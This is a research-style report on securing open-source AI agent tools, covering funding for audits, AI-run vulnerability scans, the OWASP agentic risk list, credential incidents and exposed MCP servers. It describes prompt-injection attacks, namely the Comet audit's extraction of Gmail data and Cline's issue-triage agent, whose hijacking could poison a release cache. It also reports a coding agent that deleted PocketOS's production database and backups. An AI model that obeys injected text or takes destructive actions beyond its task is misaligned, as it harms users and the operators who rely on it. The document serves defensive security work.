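The case for paying for repair has become stronger since then. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from around nine a month to roughly 70. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. In 2025 maintainers complained mainly of worthless AI-generated reports, but Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Poireault that more of the reports have been genuine since the spring of 2026. That is good for security, but genuine reports take more work because maintainers have to fix the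 flaw rather than just close the report.

The case for paying to look for flaws is that nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about. The Ada Logics review found AI-specific flaws so quickly that many agent tools probably have undiscovered ones. Auditors can also find design mistakes, and as CNCF pointed out in its 2022 post, fixing one can eliminate a whole class of flaws. For a busy maintainer, one such fix may be worth more than 20 separate bug reports.

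The two sides disagree mostly because they have different projects in mind. A famous project that receives 70 messages a month gains little from another one, and money for it should go to engineers. A small MCP server that has never received a report still needs a review. AI is making reviews much cheaper and has begun to help with repairs. According to Zorz, Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. But a human maintainer still has to judge each fix before accepting it, so maintainers' time will probably stay scarce for longer than the ability to find flaws.

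That time is often unpaid or poorly paid, though the evidence on individual incomes is weak. Most available figures are for institutional budgets, such as Apache's small one, or for grants. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, for example, grants each project $10,000 over a year. In its third session, described in GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain*, 98 maintainers from 67 projects took part, for a total of $670,000. An even split would give each maintainer less than $7,000, which helps but is not enough to replace a salary.

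An audit also takes up maintainers' time. CNCF's post lists three things an audit needs to succeed: qualified experts, good project management and engagement from maintainers. A funder can pay for the first two. If a tool's only maintainer works on it in the evenings, accepting a funded audit means spending many of those evenings on it.

### What the funding programmes pay for

Alpha-Omega, which paid for the review of 25 AI projects, is one of the largest funders. The Linux Foundation (2026) counts more than 70 Alpha-Omega grants worth over $20 million. The grants pay for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools, according to AWS, which helps fund them. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), OpenSSF credits Alpha-Omega with investing $5.8 million in 14 critical projects and with more than 60 audits and other engagements. If all the money went to those 14 projects, each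 received an average of about $414,000. Alpha-Omega evidently prefers to give a few important projects a lot of help.

In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave another $12.5 million, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage. The money is mainly meant to help maintainers handle the large number of security findings they receive, many from automated systems. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, warned in the same announcement that "grant funding alone" wouldn't solve the problem, and that overworked maintainers need help sorting the reports. Much of the new money is therefore for handling flaws that someone has already found.

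Little of Alpha-Omega's audit money seems to go directly to agent tools. Woeste (2026), who works for OSTIF, lists the reviews that OSTIF and Alpha-Omega published together in one quarter of 2026. They covered Paramiko, Requests, CacheControl and urllib3, which are Python libraries for remote logins and web requests. None is an agent tool, although many agent tools depend on such libraries and benefit indirectly. The two organisations also plan to work on projects used in AI.

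GitHub's fund supports agent tools more directly. Its first three sessions funded 138 projects. Only two or three of the 67 projects in the third session look like agent tools. The fourth session, in 2026, funded 50 projects, including at least six agent tools: OpenClaw, LangChain, Deep Agents, n8n-MCP, Nasiko and Serena. At $10,000 each, these six received about $60,000 in total, roughly the price of one audit.

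The fund, however, pays for training rather than audits. It pays maintainers to attend a three-week course on subjects such as threat modelling and AI security, and gives them access to GitHub's security experts for a year. Maintainers of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that GitHub calls its fastest-growing open-source project, came away with an incident response plan and checked their own automated build workflows. The training will probably help maintainers write safer code for years, but they are still checking their own work, and an independent audit is meant to catch what they overlook.

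The newest money comes from industry coalitions. Poireault counts at least five major efforts announced within about two months in 2026:

- Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat
- Athena, from the security company Chainguard
- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation
- the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, from a Linux Foundation forum for the financial sector
- the Open Secure AI Alliance, from Nvidia

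The US government started a sixth coalition, Gold Eagle, to receive reports of flaws and speed up patches. Poireault says the coalitions all aim to fix flaws faster, which is in line with vLLM's position.

Lightwell has $5 billion in backing, many times what all the audit programmes spend. It aims to serve Red Hat's enterprise customers where the versions of open-source packages they use are at risk. An agent tool could benefit once enough of those customers depend on it, but a tool that spread among individual developers last month would have to wait. None of the coalitions has published how much it will spend on agent tools.

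All of these records describe projects that asked for help or accepted it. OSTIF publishes the number of audits it completes, but not the number of offers that maintainers declined or never answered. GitHub names the projects it accepted but does not say how many it turned away. The vLLM exchange is public only because OSTIF's founder made the offer on an open forum. The records therefore do not show how many agent tools lack an audit because nobody offered one, and how many because a tired maintainer said no.

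## Audit reports and machine-run reviews: what reviewers found

Published audit reports show what a team of specialists looked for, what they found and how serious they thought it was. Few other sources give as much detail about the security of AI software. But these reports cover few projects, all of which volunteered for an audit, and everyone involved must agree to publication. Advisories and AI-run scans cover many more projects in less depth.

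### An audit from start to finish

The audit of Gradio is a useful example because both the auditor and the client wrote about it. Gradio is an open-source Python library for putting a web page in front of a machine-learning model. It isn't an agent framework, but it accepts files from strangers, holds access tokens and often runs on a developer's own machine, so it has many of the same problems. Hugging Face, which owns Gradio, hired Trail of Bits to examine version 5 before its release in October 2024. *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024), Trail of Bits' catalogue entry, lists four weeks of effort. The Gradio team praised how much the auditors had found within two weeks, so two people probably shared the work. Trail of Bits files this audit under "Technology Product Reviews", so its two AI-labelled entries undercount its AI work.

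The client and auditors first agree on an audit's scope, including which version and components to examine and for how long. Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024) describes two parts: the server that each Gradio user runs and the sharing service. The sharing service is a group of machines that Gradio's owners operate to give a demo on somebody's laptop a public web address.

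The next step is the threat model, which was difficult to define for Gradio because people use it in so many ways, with or without logins, on private laptops or public servers. Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5* sorts the main findings into four such scenarios. For the server, the auditors asked whether an attacker could take any file from a user's machine, put a file anywhere on it, make the server send requests into the user's internal network, run arbitrary code, or bypass the login. These questions closely match an agent review's concerns with egress, write paths, input parsing and credentials, although they weren't written with agents in mind.

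The auditors then read the code. Software can do part of this, and Trail of Bits (2025) lists the static analysers Semgrep and CodeQL among its tools. Human reviewers also notice developers' habits, such as Gradio's developers writing their own versions of several security-critical functions for handling file paths. Home-made versions of such functions often contain mistakes, but writing them isn't a flaw in itself, and the auditors rated the finding "informational".

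In dynamic tests, the auditors run the software and attack it. They found Gradio's most alarming flaw on the sharing service, where a misconfigured web server exposed an internal control interface. They used it to gain full control of the machine that gives each shared demo the address to connect to. An attacker with that control could have routed every shared demo's traffic through their own machine and recorded uploaded files and chatbot conversations.

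The auditors rated eight of the 27 findings high severity, one medium, 11 low and six informational. They rated the remaining finding, a secret key for the chat service Slack in a public repository, undetermined, presumably because they couldn't tell what the key still gave access to. Some ratings depended on how people deploy the software. For example, two of the high-severity flaws let a malicious website take over a visitor's Gradio account, which is a risk only on servers that have accounts.

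An audit ends with a report and a check of the fixes. Trail of Bits checked the fixes to Gradio and concluded that its developers had adequately addressed every reported issue. The developers also encrypted the sharing service's connections, deleted a lot of old code, and added static analysis and fuzzing, which may prevent more flaws than the individual fixes did. Hugging Face published the full report.

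### A flaw that survived the audit

In February 2026 the security company Tenable (2026) reported another flaw in Gradio. Apps running outside Hugging Face's hosting service could switch on a stand-in login feature, and a visitor who used it received the server owner's Hugging Face token in a form that was easy to decode. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-63* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, the flaw was present from version 4.16.0 until version 6.6.0 fixed it. That range includes the version Trail of Bits audited.

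The auditors' one medium-severity finding concerns apps with this kind of login, so they had looked at such apps. They may have missed the token flaw or run out of time before reaching that code. A credential remained exposed for more than another year after four weeks of specialist work and a clean check of the fixes. Severity ratings also depend on judgement. OSV scores the flaw 5.9 out of 10, which counts as medium, while Tenable rates it high.

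### An audit of an agent

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can read pages and use the accounts the user is logged in to. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test the browser before launch. Comet is closed source, but this report includes the published account of the test because public reviews of agents are rare.

*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how the auditors built a threat model and used it to decide which attacks to try. They demonstrated four prompt injection techniques, each of which could extract private information from a user's Gmail. They say the attacks worked because the product did not treat outside content as untrusted input.

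Most of the Gradio findings point to a line of code or a setting that somebody could correct. The Comet findings are harder to trace to a single flaw, because the assistant reads web pages, opens the user's mail and sends requests to websites, which gives it all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" by design. Perplexity had to decide what the assistant should be allowed to do after reading an untrusted page, which is a decision about the product as much as the code.

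### What OWASP's agentic list covers

The reviewers of the 25 AI projects used OWASP's older list of AI risks as a guide. In December 2025 OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which many reviewers now use as a starting point. Its ten risks cover credentials, egress, write paths and input parsing unevenly.

| OWASP risk | What it means | Closest area |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Outside text changes what the agent is trying to do | All four |
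| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Egress, writes |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses or inherits access beyond its task | Credentials |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Tools, servers or components from elsewhere are flawed or malicious | None directly |
| Unexpected code execution | Text becomes running code | Parsing |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted text stays in what the agent stores and rereads | Writes |
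| Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from one another | Parsing, credentials |
| Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | None directly |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | None directly |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose | None directly |

Egress has no entry of its own. The Comet findings would probably go under goal hijack, and arguably under tool misuse too. A reviewer could test for both without listing every route by which data can leave the pipeline.

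The list also leaves the details to the reviewer. The entry "identity and privilege abuse" would lead the reviewer to check the issue-sorting agent's repository token, but the reviewer would have to open the token's settings to learn whether it also permits code changes. A reviewer can't learn from any general list what a tool is for or whose instructions it should obey, and the second question has turned out to matter a great deal in practice.

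### PraisonAI and OpenClaw

Some open-source agent tools have received intense outside scrutiny that led to advisories rather than an audit report. The largest recent case is PraisonAI, a framework for building agents with about 8,400 GitHub stars. Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* analysed 1,352 advisories for Python packages from the first half of 2026. PraisonAI had 120 of them, more than any other project, and 83% of those were rated high or critical. Costa works for Safety, which sells vulnerability data and so benefits from making the problem look big, but the underlying records are public.

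The advisories came in bursts, with 38 on 18 June alone. Many have the same style, tracing untrusted input line by line from where it enters the code to where it does harm. Costa concludes that somebody examined the project systematically but can't tell from the records whether AI did the work. LangChain and its related packages, which are far better known, had six advisories in the same period. As with CVE counts, the difference may only reflect how hard people searched for vulnerabilities.

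All 120 PraisonAI advisories list a fixed version. That reflects well on the maintainers, but it is common, because projects usually publish an advisory once they have a fix. Costa checked 261 advisories for the seven AI packages with the most advisories, and 250 listed a fixed version. A listed version also doesn't show that an outsider tested the fix, as Trail of Bits did for Gradio.

OpenClaw, the fast-growing personal agent, received similar attention early in 2026, when it had 200,000 stars and people were giving it access to their email, calendars and command lines. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that an AI system from the security company AISLE found the vulnerabilities behind 15 of the project's 73 published advisories within a couple of weeks. One was critical, nine were high and five moderate, and OpenClaw's developers have patched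 all 15. Fort co-founded AISLE and the post is an advertisement, but anyone can check the count because the advisories credit three named people at AISLE as reporters or analysts.

Most of the 15 flaws concerned who may give the agent instructions. OpenClaw takes messages from phone calls, chat services and other channels, and each channel has its own check on the sender. In the critical case, the check on phone calls let through some anonymous callers, who could then use the agent's tools. Other flaws were more like parsing errors. For instance, the code that decided whether a command was permitted did not always interpret it the same way as the system that ran it.

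Costa's figures show a similar pattern across AI tools for Python. Missing logins, missing permission checks and access to other users' records made up 29% of the AI advisories. Advisories for web frameworks more often involved older problems with how pages display text. The AI tools often put an agent on the network before anyone had decided who should have access to it.

Neither the four areas nor OWASP's list covers who can start a session. A reviewer can establish what the keys give access to, where data goes, what the agent writes and how it parses text without asking that question. It belongs in the threat model, and the two cases suggest it should be near the top.

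### AI search with human checking

The AISLE work was a machine-run review of a single project. Much larger programmes now exist, and they differ mainly in how much checking people do before a maintainer sees any findings.

In November 2026 GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, published results from a pilot codenamed MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps. A Microsoft security model scanned the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix before writing to the maintainers.

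Two of the six projects, AutoGPT and FastMCP (a framework for building MCP servers), are agent tools. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. The latest official releases therefore still contained the other 85 flaws.

Human checking took about two days per project. The total for the six projects was between 12 and 84 person-days, depending on whether the two days were the whole team's time or each researcher's. Even the higher figure averages 14 person-days per project, less than the four weeks that Trail of Bits spent on Gradio. But the pilot's researchers were checking a list that a model had already made, so their figures exclude most of the time spent searching.

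The reduction from thousands to 99 does not give a false-alarm rate, because the raw total included duplicates. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI sweep of 19,000 MCP server repositories, gives a better idea of how unreliable raw findings can be. The first agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second agent on the same model kept just over 15,000 of them. The researchers then had another cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than a person, check a random sample of 2,287 of these, and it upheld only 438, or 19%. Haiku could also be wrong, but a maintainer who skipped this last check would have had a very different picture of the findings.

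GitHub's Security Lab also runs its own audits with AI agents. In *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), the Lab's Peter Stöckli explains that the agent starts with a threat model that lists the software's components, its entry points and what users can do, and records what the developers intended. Running commands may be a library's whole purpose, so a function that does this is an exploitable flaw only when running commands is an unintended side effect and untrusted data can reach the function.

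According to Stöckli, language models are particularly good at spotting inconsistencies, such as a permission check that several similar functions have and one lacks. The flaws in OpenClaw and PraisonAI fit this pattern. A researcher at the Lab checks every report, usually sends it from a personal account, and then helps to write and test the fix. Stöckli puts the Lab's fix rate at 95% and attributes it partly to this help.

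Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme with OpenAI in which Trail of Bits engineers used a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 to search open-source projects for bugs. In the first week they found hundreds and filed 64 pull requests and 51 issues across 19 projects. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers review findings before they reach maintainers. Projects that apply and are accepted get a Trail of Bits engineer for a week, and the work includes patches, which makes it close to a small audit.

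### Anthropic's figures and OSS Scanner

The most complete figures come from Anthropic, which has been scanning open-source software with its Claude models. By 2 November 2026, it had found 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Six outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%).

That rate is high, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers may decline to fix, some of which fall outside a project's threat model. The company also prioritizes findings that look critical or high-severity, so the firms did not check a random sample, and the 94% rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates.

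Repair is much further behind. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or 12%. Maintainers had answered 3,635 of the reports. Many reports were probably too recent for a patch, and the total includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without the outside check. Even so, 12% is far below the 97% fix rate in the CNCF's audit programme, where every project had agreed to take part.

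Human review is also falling behind. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), dated 8 October, reports over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. Less than four weeks later, the dashboard listed about 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews. The two sets of figures may not match exactly, but the backlog is clearly growing.

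OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched that day, lets projects bypass the queue. Projects that sign up get free periodic scans and receive the reports without human review. Penetration testers had assessed 97 high and critical findings from an early version, across 48 projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. If later scans are as accurate, human confirmation of the most severe findings adds little beyond removing duplicates. However, the trial covered only findings rated high or critical, and Anthropic concedes that reports can exaggerate severity or be wrong about a project's security assumptions.

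| Review | Who checked the findings | Result of checking | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits on Gradio | The auditors | 27 findings | All dealt with, on a second check |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | Seven Microsoft researchers | Thousands of raw findings reduced to 99 reports | 55 fixed, 14 of them released |
| GitHub Security Lab | Its own researchers | They check every report | 95% fixed, by the Lab's account |
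| Anthropic's disclosure programme | Six outside firms, for part of the total | 94.2% of 6,376 confirmed | 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched |
| OSS Scanner, early version | Penetration testers, in a trial | 96 of 97 real, including 11 duplicates | – |

Repair rates seem to rise roughly with the amount of help that came with each report. GitHub's Lab and Trail of Bits stay with a project until the fix works. It is hard to say how much of the gap in repair rates this help explains, because the timing also differed.

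### Do scans make commissioned audits unnecessary?

A maintainer could reasonably ask why anyone should pay $40,000 or more for an audit when a company will scan the code for free. The case for using the scan to find mistakes in code is already strong and getting stronger. Anthropic says models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people", although reports from about 18 months earlier had been "appalling".

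Model-run scans cover far more projects than audits do. Anthropic reported flaws to 680 projects in about a year, while OSTIF published 24 audits in 2025. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes work to extend model-run scans across the foundation's hundreds of projects, more than any audit budget could cover. The foundation's security team had found the scan results for two projects specific and well reasoned.

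But young agent tools are again a low priority. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service takes established projects with a critical effect on infrastructure and user security, and brand-new ones "do not typically qualify". The CVEs that Anthropic's disclosure programme has published so far are mostly memory errors in long-established software such as Wireshark and FreeRDP, and none is in an agent framework. The maintainer of a newly popular tool can pay for a scan with a commercial model, and probably should. Trend Micro's experience suggests having a second model check the results.

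Even a free scan takes up maintainers' time. An ImageMagick maintainer in the GitHub pilot said that reading and understanding an ordinary security report used to take between 30 minutes and an hour. The pilot's projects received 16 or 17 reports each on average, which at that pace would take one or two working days to read, before any fixes. Anthropic recommends OSS Scanner only to teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

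Scans can also be repeated, which is an advantage because an audit covers only one version. OSS Scanner looks for newly introduced flaws and for old ones that earlier scans missed. Gradio's token flaw lasted through two years of releases, so repeated scans would have had many chances to find it, though nobody knows whether they would have.

Models can evidently reason about design, although people who defend audits often say that machines find bugs and humans find design flaws. AISLE's system found failures in the checks that decide who controls an agent, and GitHub's agent writes a threat model before it looks for flaws. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that models often lack knowledge that isn't in the code, such as which users the developers trust and which risks they have accepted. OSS Scanner lets maintainers supply some of this by specifying which inputs to treat as hostile. Maintainers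 who have never written a threat model have little to supply. Writing one takes a day or two and would also improve every later scan.

A better argument for audits is that they can test live deployments. Trail of Bits gained control of a Gradio server through a setting on a live machine that Gradio's owners ran, which a scan of the library alone would have missed. Testing a live service also requires its owner's permission, which a commissioned audit includes. In an agent pipeline, live settings such as a token's permissions often matter most. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues more broadly that security work should move beyond counting vulnerabilities and look at a project as a whole.

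An audit also makes a named firm answerable for the review. The firm states what it examined, defends its severity ratings and comes back to test the fixes. Audit firms don't guarantee that software is safe, and the Gradio case shows why they shouldn't. But readers can use a firm's statement of scope to judge how much a short list of findings is worth. When a model's scan finds nothing, the code could be sound, or the model could have failed to analyze it correctly.

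Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later confirm that the details haven't changed. In its November update, it also lowered three totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates. These measures help keep the record of findings accurate, but they can't show what the scans missed.

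Independence is harder to judge. Anthropic created MCP and sells the models on which many agent tools run. When an agent obeys a malicious web page, somebody has to decide whether to blame the tool, the model or both, and a company that sells the model has an incentive to blame the tool. If a developer wrote a tool with the same model that later reviews it, the review could also miss mistakes the model made when writing the code. Nothing in the published results shows that either problem has distorted a review. The six outside firms reduce the risk from Anthropic's incentives because they judge the findings themselves, but they see only what Claude has already flagged.

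Commissioned reviewers also have ties to AI companies. Hugging Face chose and hired the firm that audited Gradio, and Trail of Bits now works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet. Cohere, which develops language models, bought AISLE, Fort's company, in November 2026. Capable reviewers with no connection to a model developer are becoming hard to find, so a report should at least name who paid for the review and which models the reviewers used.

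Scans therefore make only part of an audit unnecessary. It is hard to justify paying specialists to spend weeks reading an agent tool's code line by line before a good model has scanned it. The same money would go further if the specialists started from the model's findings and spent their time on the threat model, the live settings, the combinations of tools and the fixes. For a small project, that might take one or two weeks rather than four. To test this, a funder could commission both an audit and a scan of the same version of one agent tool, keep the two teams apart, and publish both lists of findings.

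## Incidents and live scans: what to check about credentials and permissions

Source code rarely shows what an agent's keys allow, so incident reports and scans of running servers are better evidence on credentials. They show how agents end up with more permissions than their tasks need, and how much damage those extra permissions can do.

### Everything the keys allow

An agent's credential scope is everything the keys within its reach allow, whatever its task. This is because a service that receives a valid key checks the key's permissions and has no information about the task.

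*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, applies the same reasoning to tools: someone who manipulates an agent gains the combined abilities of every tool it has loaded. Those abilities also tend to grow, because developers add permissions for new features and don't remove them when they drop a feature.

In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged a routine task and deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, which runs a platform for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and involved no attacker. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. The agent had used a token that PocketOS created only to add and remove web domains. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane of PocketOS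 said the company had no idea that the token had "blanket authority" over the entire API of its hosting provider, Railway.

Even an honest answer about what the token was for would not have told a reviewer what it permitted. A reviewer has to establish the permissions from the provider's settings or documentation, or with a harmless test.

### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program that somebody leads into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on shared computers.

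The company offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company also let the compiler write in its own directory to record usage statistics, and that directory also contained the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

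The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from both the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which it was using for a particular write. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added a permission. A reviewer should therefore review code again when its permissions change, even if the code is unchanged.

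Hardy's solution is a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to write to the billing file would have none to give.

The issue-sorting agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the maintainer's token and reads strangers' issues, so if a stranger's text persuades it to act, the repository receives a valid request made with the maintainer's token. Hardy's solution only partly helps. For each issue, ordinary code could give the agent a new token that works only on that issue, so a hijacked run couldn't touch anything else. But the model would still mix the maintainer's words with the stranger's when deciding how to use that token.

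### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline, an open-source coding agent, had a real issue-sorting agent much like the invented one. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that on 21 December 2025 its developers added an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude analysed new issues and could run shell commands. Any GitHub user could attempt a prompt injection by opening an issue.

The job had permission only to read the repository's code and write to issues, so a reviewer who checked only its token might well have approved it. But it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later builds, with the nightly job that published Cline's releases and had access to the publishing tokens. Someone who took control of the agent could plant files in the cache that the nightly job would later run. Checking only the permissions on an agent's own keys can therefore underestimate its access, because a resource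 it shares with a more powerful program can lead to that program's keys as well.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan published the report on 9 February, when it removed the job within 30 minutes. While replacing its tokens, the team deleted the wrong one for npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. The team checked npm's management page and saw no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one, which still worked.

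Eight days later, somebody used the token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed the personal agent OpenClaw. That version was available for about eight hours. Cline compared it with the previous release and found no malicious code, so the damage was slight, but whoever had the token could have sent malware to everyone who updated. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and it now tests revoked credentials directly instead of relying only on a dashboard.

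### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets software call many companies' language models through one interface, so it often runs on machines that hold valuable keys. Agent frameworks and MCP servers can also install it as a dependency.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack, provisionally, to a security scanner. The project ran the scanner, called Trivy, as part of its automated build, and attackers had already compromised Trivy itself. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, who are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe three contributing causes:

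- The build didn't fix the version of Trivy it used, which let a compromised one in.
- All the build steps shared one environment.
- That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI and on two services for packaged software.

A scanner doesn't need publishing credentials to read code, but this one had access to them. The attackers apparently stole them and uploaded malicious versions to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its GitHub repository, so even a thorough audit of the public source code would have missed the attack.

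The malicious versions searched each machine for environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts, often including keys), SSH keys for logging in to other computers, cloud credentials, database passwords, and tokens for Kubernetes, which manages large groups of servers. They then encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. There appears to be no public count of the credentials stolen.

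The accounts disagree about how long this lasted. LiteLLM says the versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. PyPI's figure is more convincing, partly because PyPI carried out the quarantine. The download count also fits it better. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or at most about 2,000 a minute, so 40 minutes would produce about 80,000 downloads even if every one of them fetched a malicious version. (Automated builds make up many of these downloads, so the number of people affected was surely much smaller.)

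LiteLLM's official Docker image used fixed versions of its dependencies, so its users were unaffected, as was anyone who stayed on an earlier release. But people who had never chosen LiteLLM could be affected if another tool installed the newest version for them.

LiteLLM advised affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised, including API keys, cloud keys and any secrets in configuration files. The compromise exposed everything that LiteLLM's process could read. The company replaced its own keys and maintainer accounts, brought in Google's Mandiant security team, and paused releases until 30 March, when it published a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline.

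Narrower credentials would have helped in LiteLLM's build, where a scanner without access to the publishing keys could not have leaked them. PyPI recommends replacing such keys with Trusted Publishers, which issues short-lived tokens that a thief can't store for later. Short-lived tokens alone would probably not have been enough, though, because malicious code inside a job that is allowed to request a publishing token can request one too. Separating scanning from publishing matters more. LiteLLM has begun to run its tests, scans and publishing in isolated environments, and to move to short-lived tokens.

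Narrower credentials would not have prevented the theft from users' machines, but they would have made the stolen credentials less valuable. A stolen token that can only comment on one repository is a nuisance, while a company could lose all its data if someone stole an administrator's key to its cloud account.

The PocketOS, Cline and LiteLLM incidents are good evidence of how agents lose or misuse credentials, but not of how often it happens. They became public because somebody noticed the damage and published an account. A company that never noticed a theft, or kept quiet about it, would leave no report.

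### Keys in readable files

Stealing keys from an agent's machine can take much less effort than compromising a package. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes MCP software that stored long-term API keys in plain text files, often ones that every user and program on the computer could read. The examples included official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps.

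Many of the keys came from configuration files. On a Mac, every account on the machine could read Claude Desktop's configuration file. Other keys came from conversations, because some tools encouraged users to type a key into the chat and let the model pass it on. Cursor and Windsurf, two AI code editors, then saved the conversation, including the key, in log files that every account could read.

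A community-made server for Figma, a design service, had both problems. It took the user's token through the chat and saved it to a file that other users could read and, on some systems, change. Someone who could change the file could replace the token with one for their own Figma account, and the victim would then unknowingly save confidential designs to that account.

The post dates from April 2025, and the named products may have changed since then, but the habit was widespread. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* examined the code of 19,402 MCP servers and found recommendations to pass secrets through a file called .env in 9,294 of them (48%). Trend Micro counts all of these as insecure, which is a bit harsh. A .env file that only its owner can read is far safer than a password in public code, though it still gathers several keys in one predictable place.

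Trail of Bits recommends OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in on a service's own page and grant a program limited access, usually through a short-lived token. Where a service doesn't support OAuth, the operating system's encrypted password store is the next best choice. Neither method stops a hijacked agent from misusing a key, because the agent can call the tool that holds the key without stealing it from storage.

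### Servers that anyone can call

Some MCP servers on the public internet let anyone use their tools without a key. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP session and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. A manual check of 100 of these found one that wasn't an MCP server.

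| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

An open server can be harmless, since a tool that searches public documentation doesn't need a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 40% figure is therefore a good estimate of how many exposed servers lack a login, but it shouldn't be read as the share that are leaking important data.

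Requiring a login doesn't by itself make a server secure either. The team tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 confirmed flaws, with at least one in each server. In 96.6% of the servers, at least one flaw was in automatic registration, which lets a new client program register without anyone's approval. A server that checks registrations poorly may accept one that sends the user's authorisation to an attacker, who gains access to the user's account if the user approves the login.

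The 119 servers don't represent OAuth servers in general. The researchers tested only those with automatic registration and had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls, servers that are probably among the better protected.

In *Exposed by Design*, the independent researcher Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 internet-facing MCP servers in July 2026, tested 414 of them, and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. That figure is easy to misread, because many of those servers used some other check, such as a fixed token. In the one scan that counted servers with no check at all, 106 of 464 (23%) let anyone call their tools. That is well below the 40% in the larger study, but Padilla found servers through different sources, so the gap isn't evidence that practice has improved.

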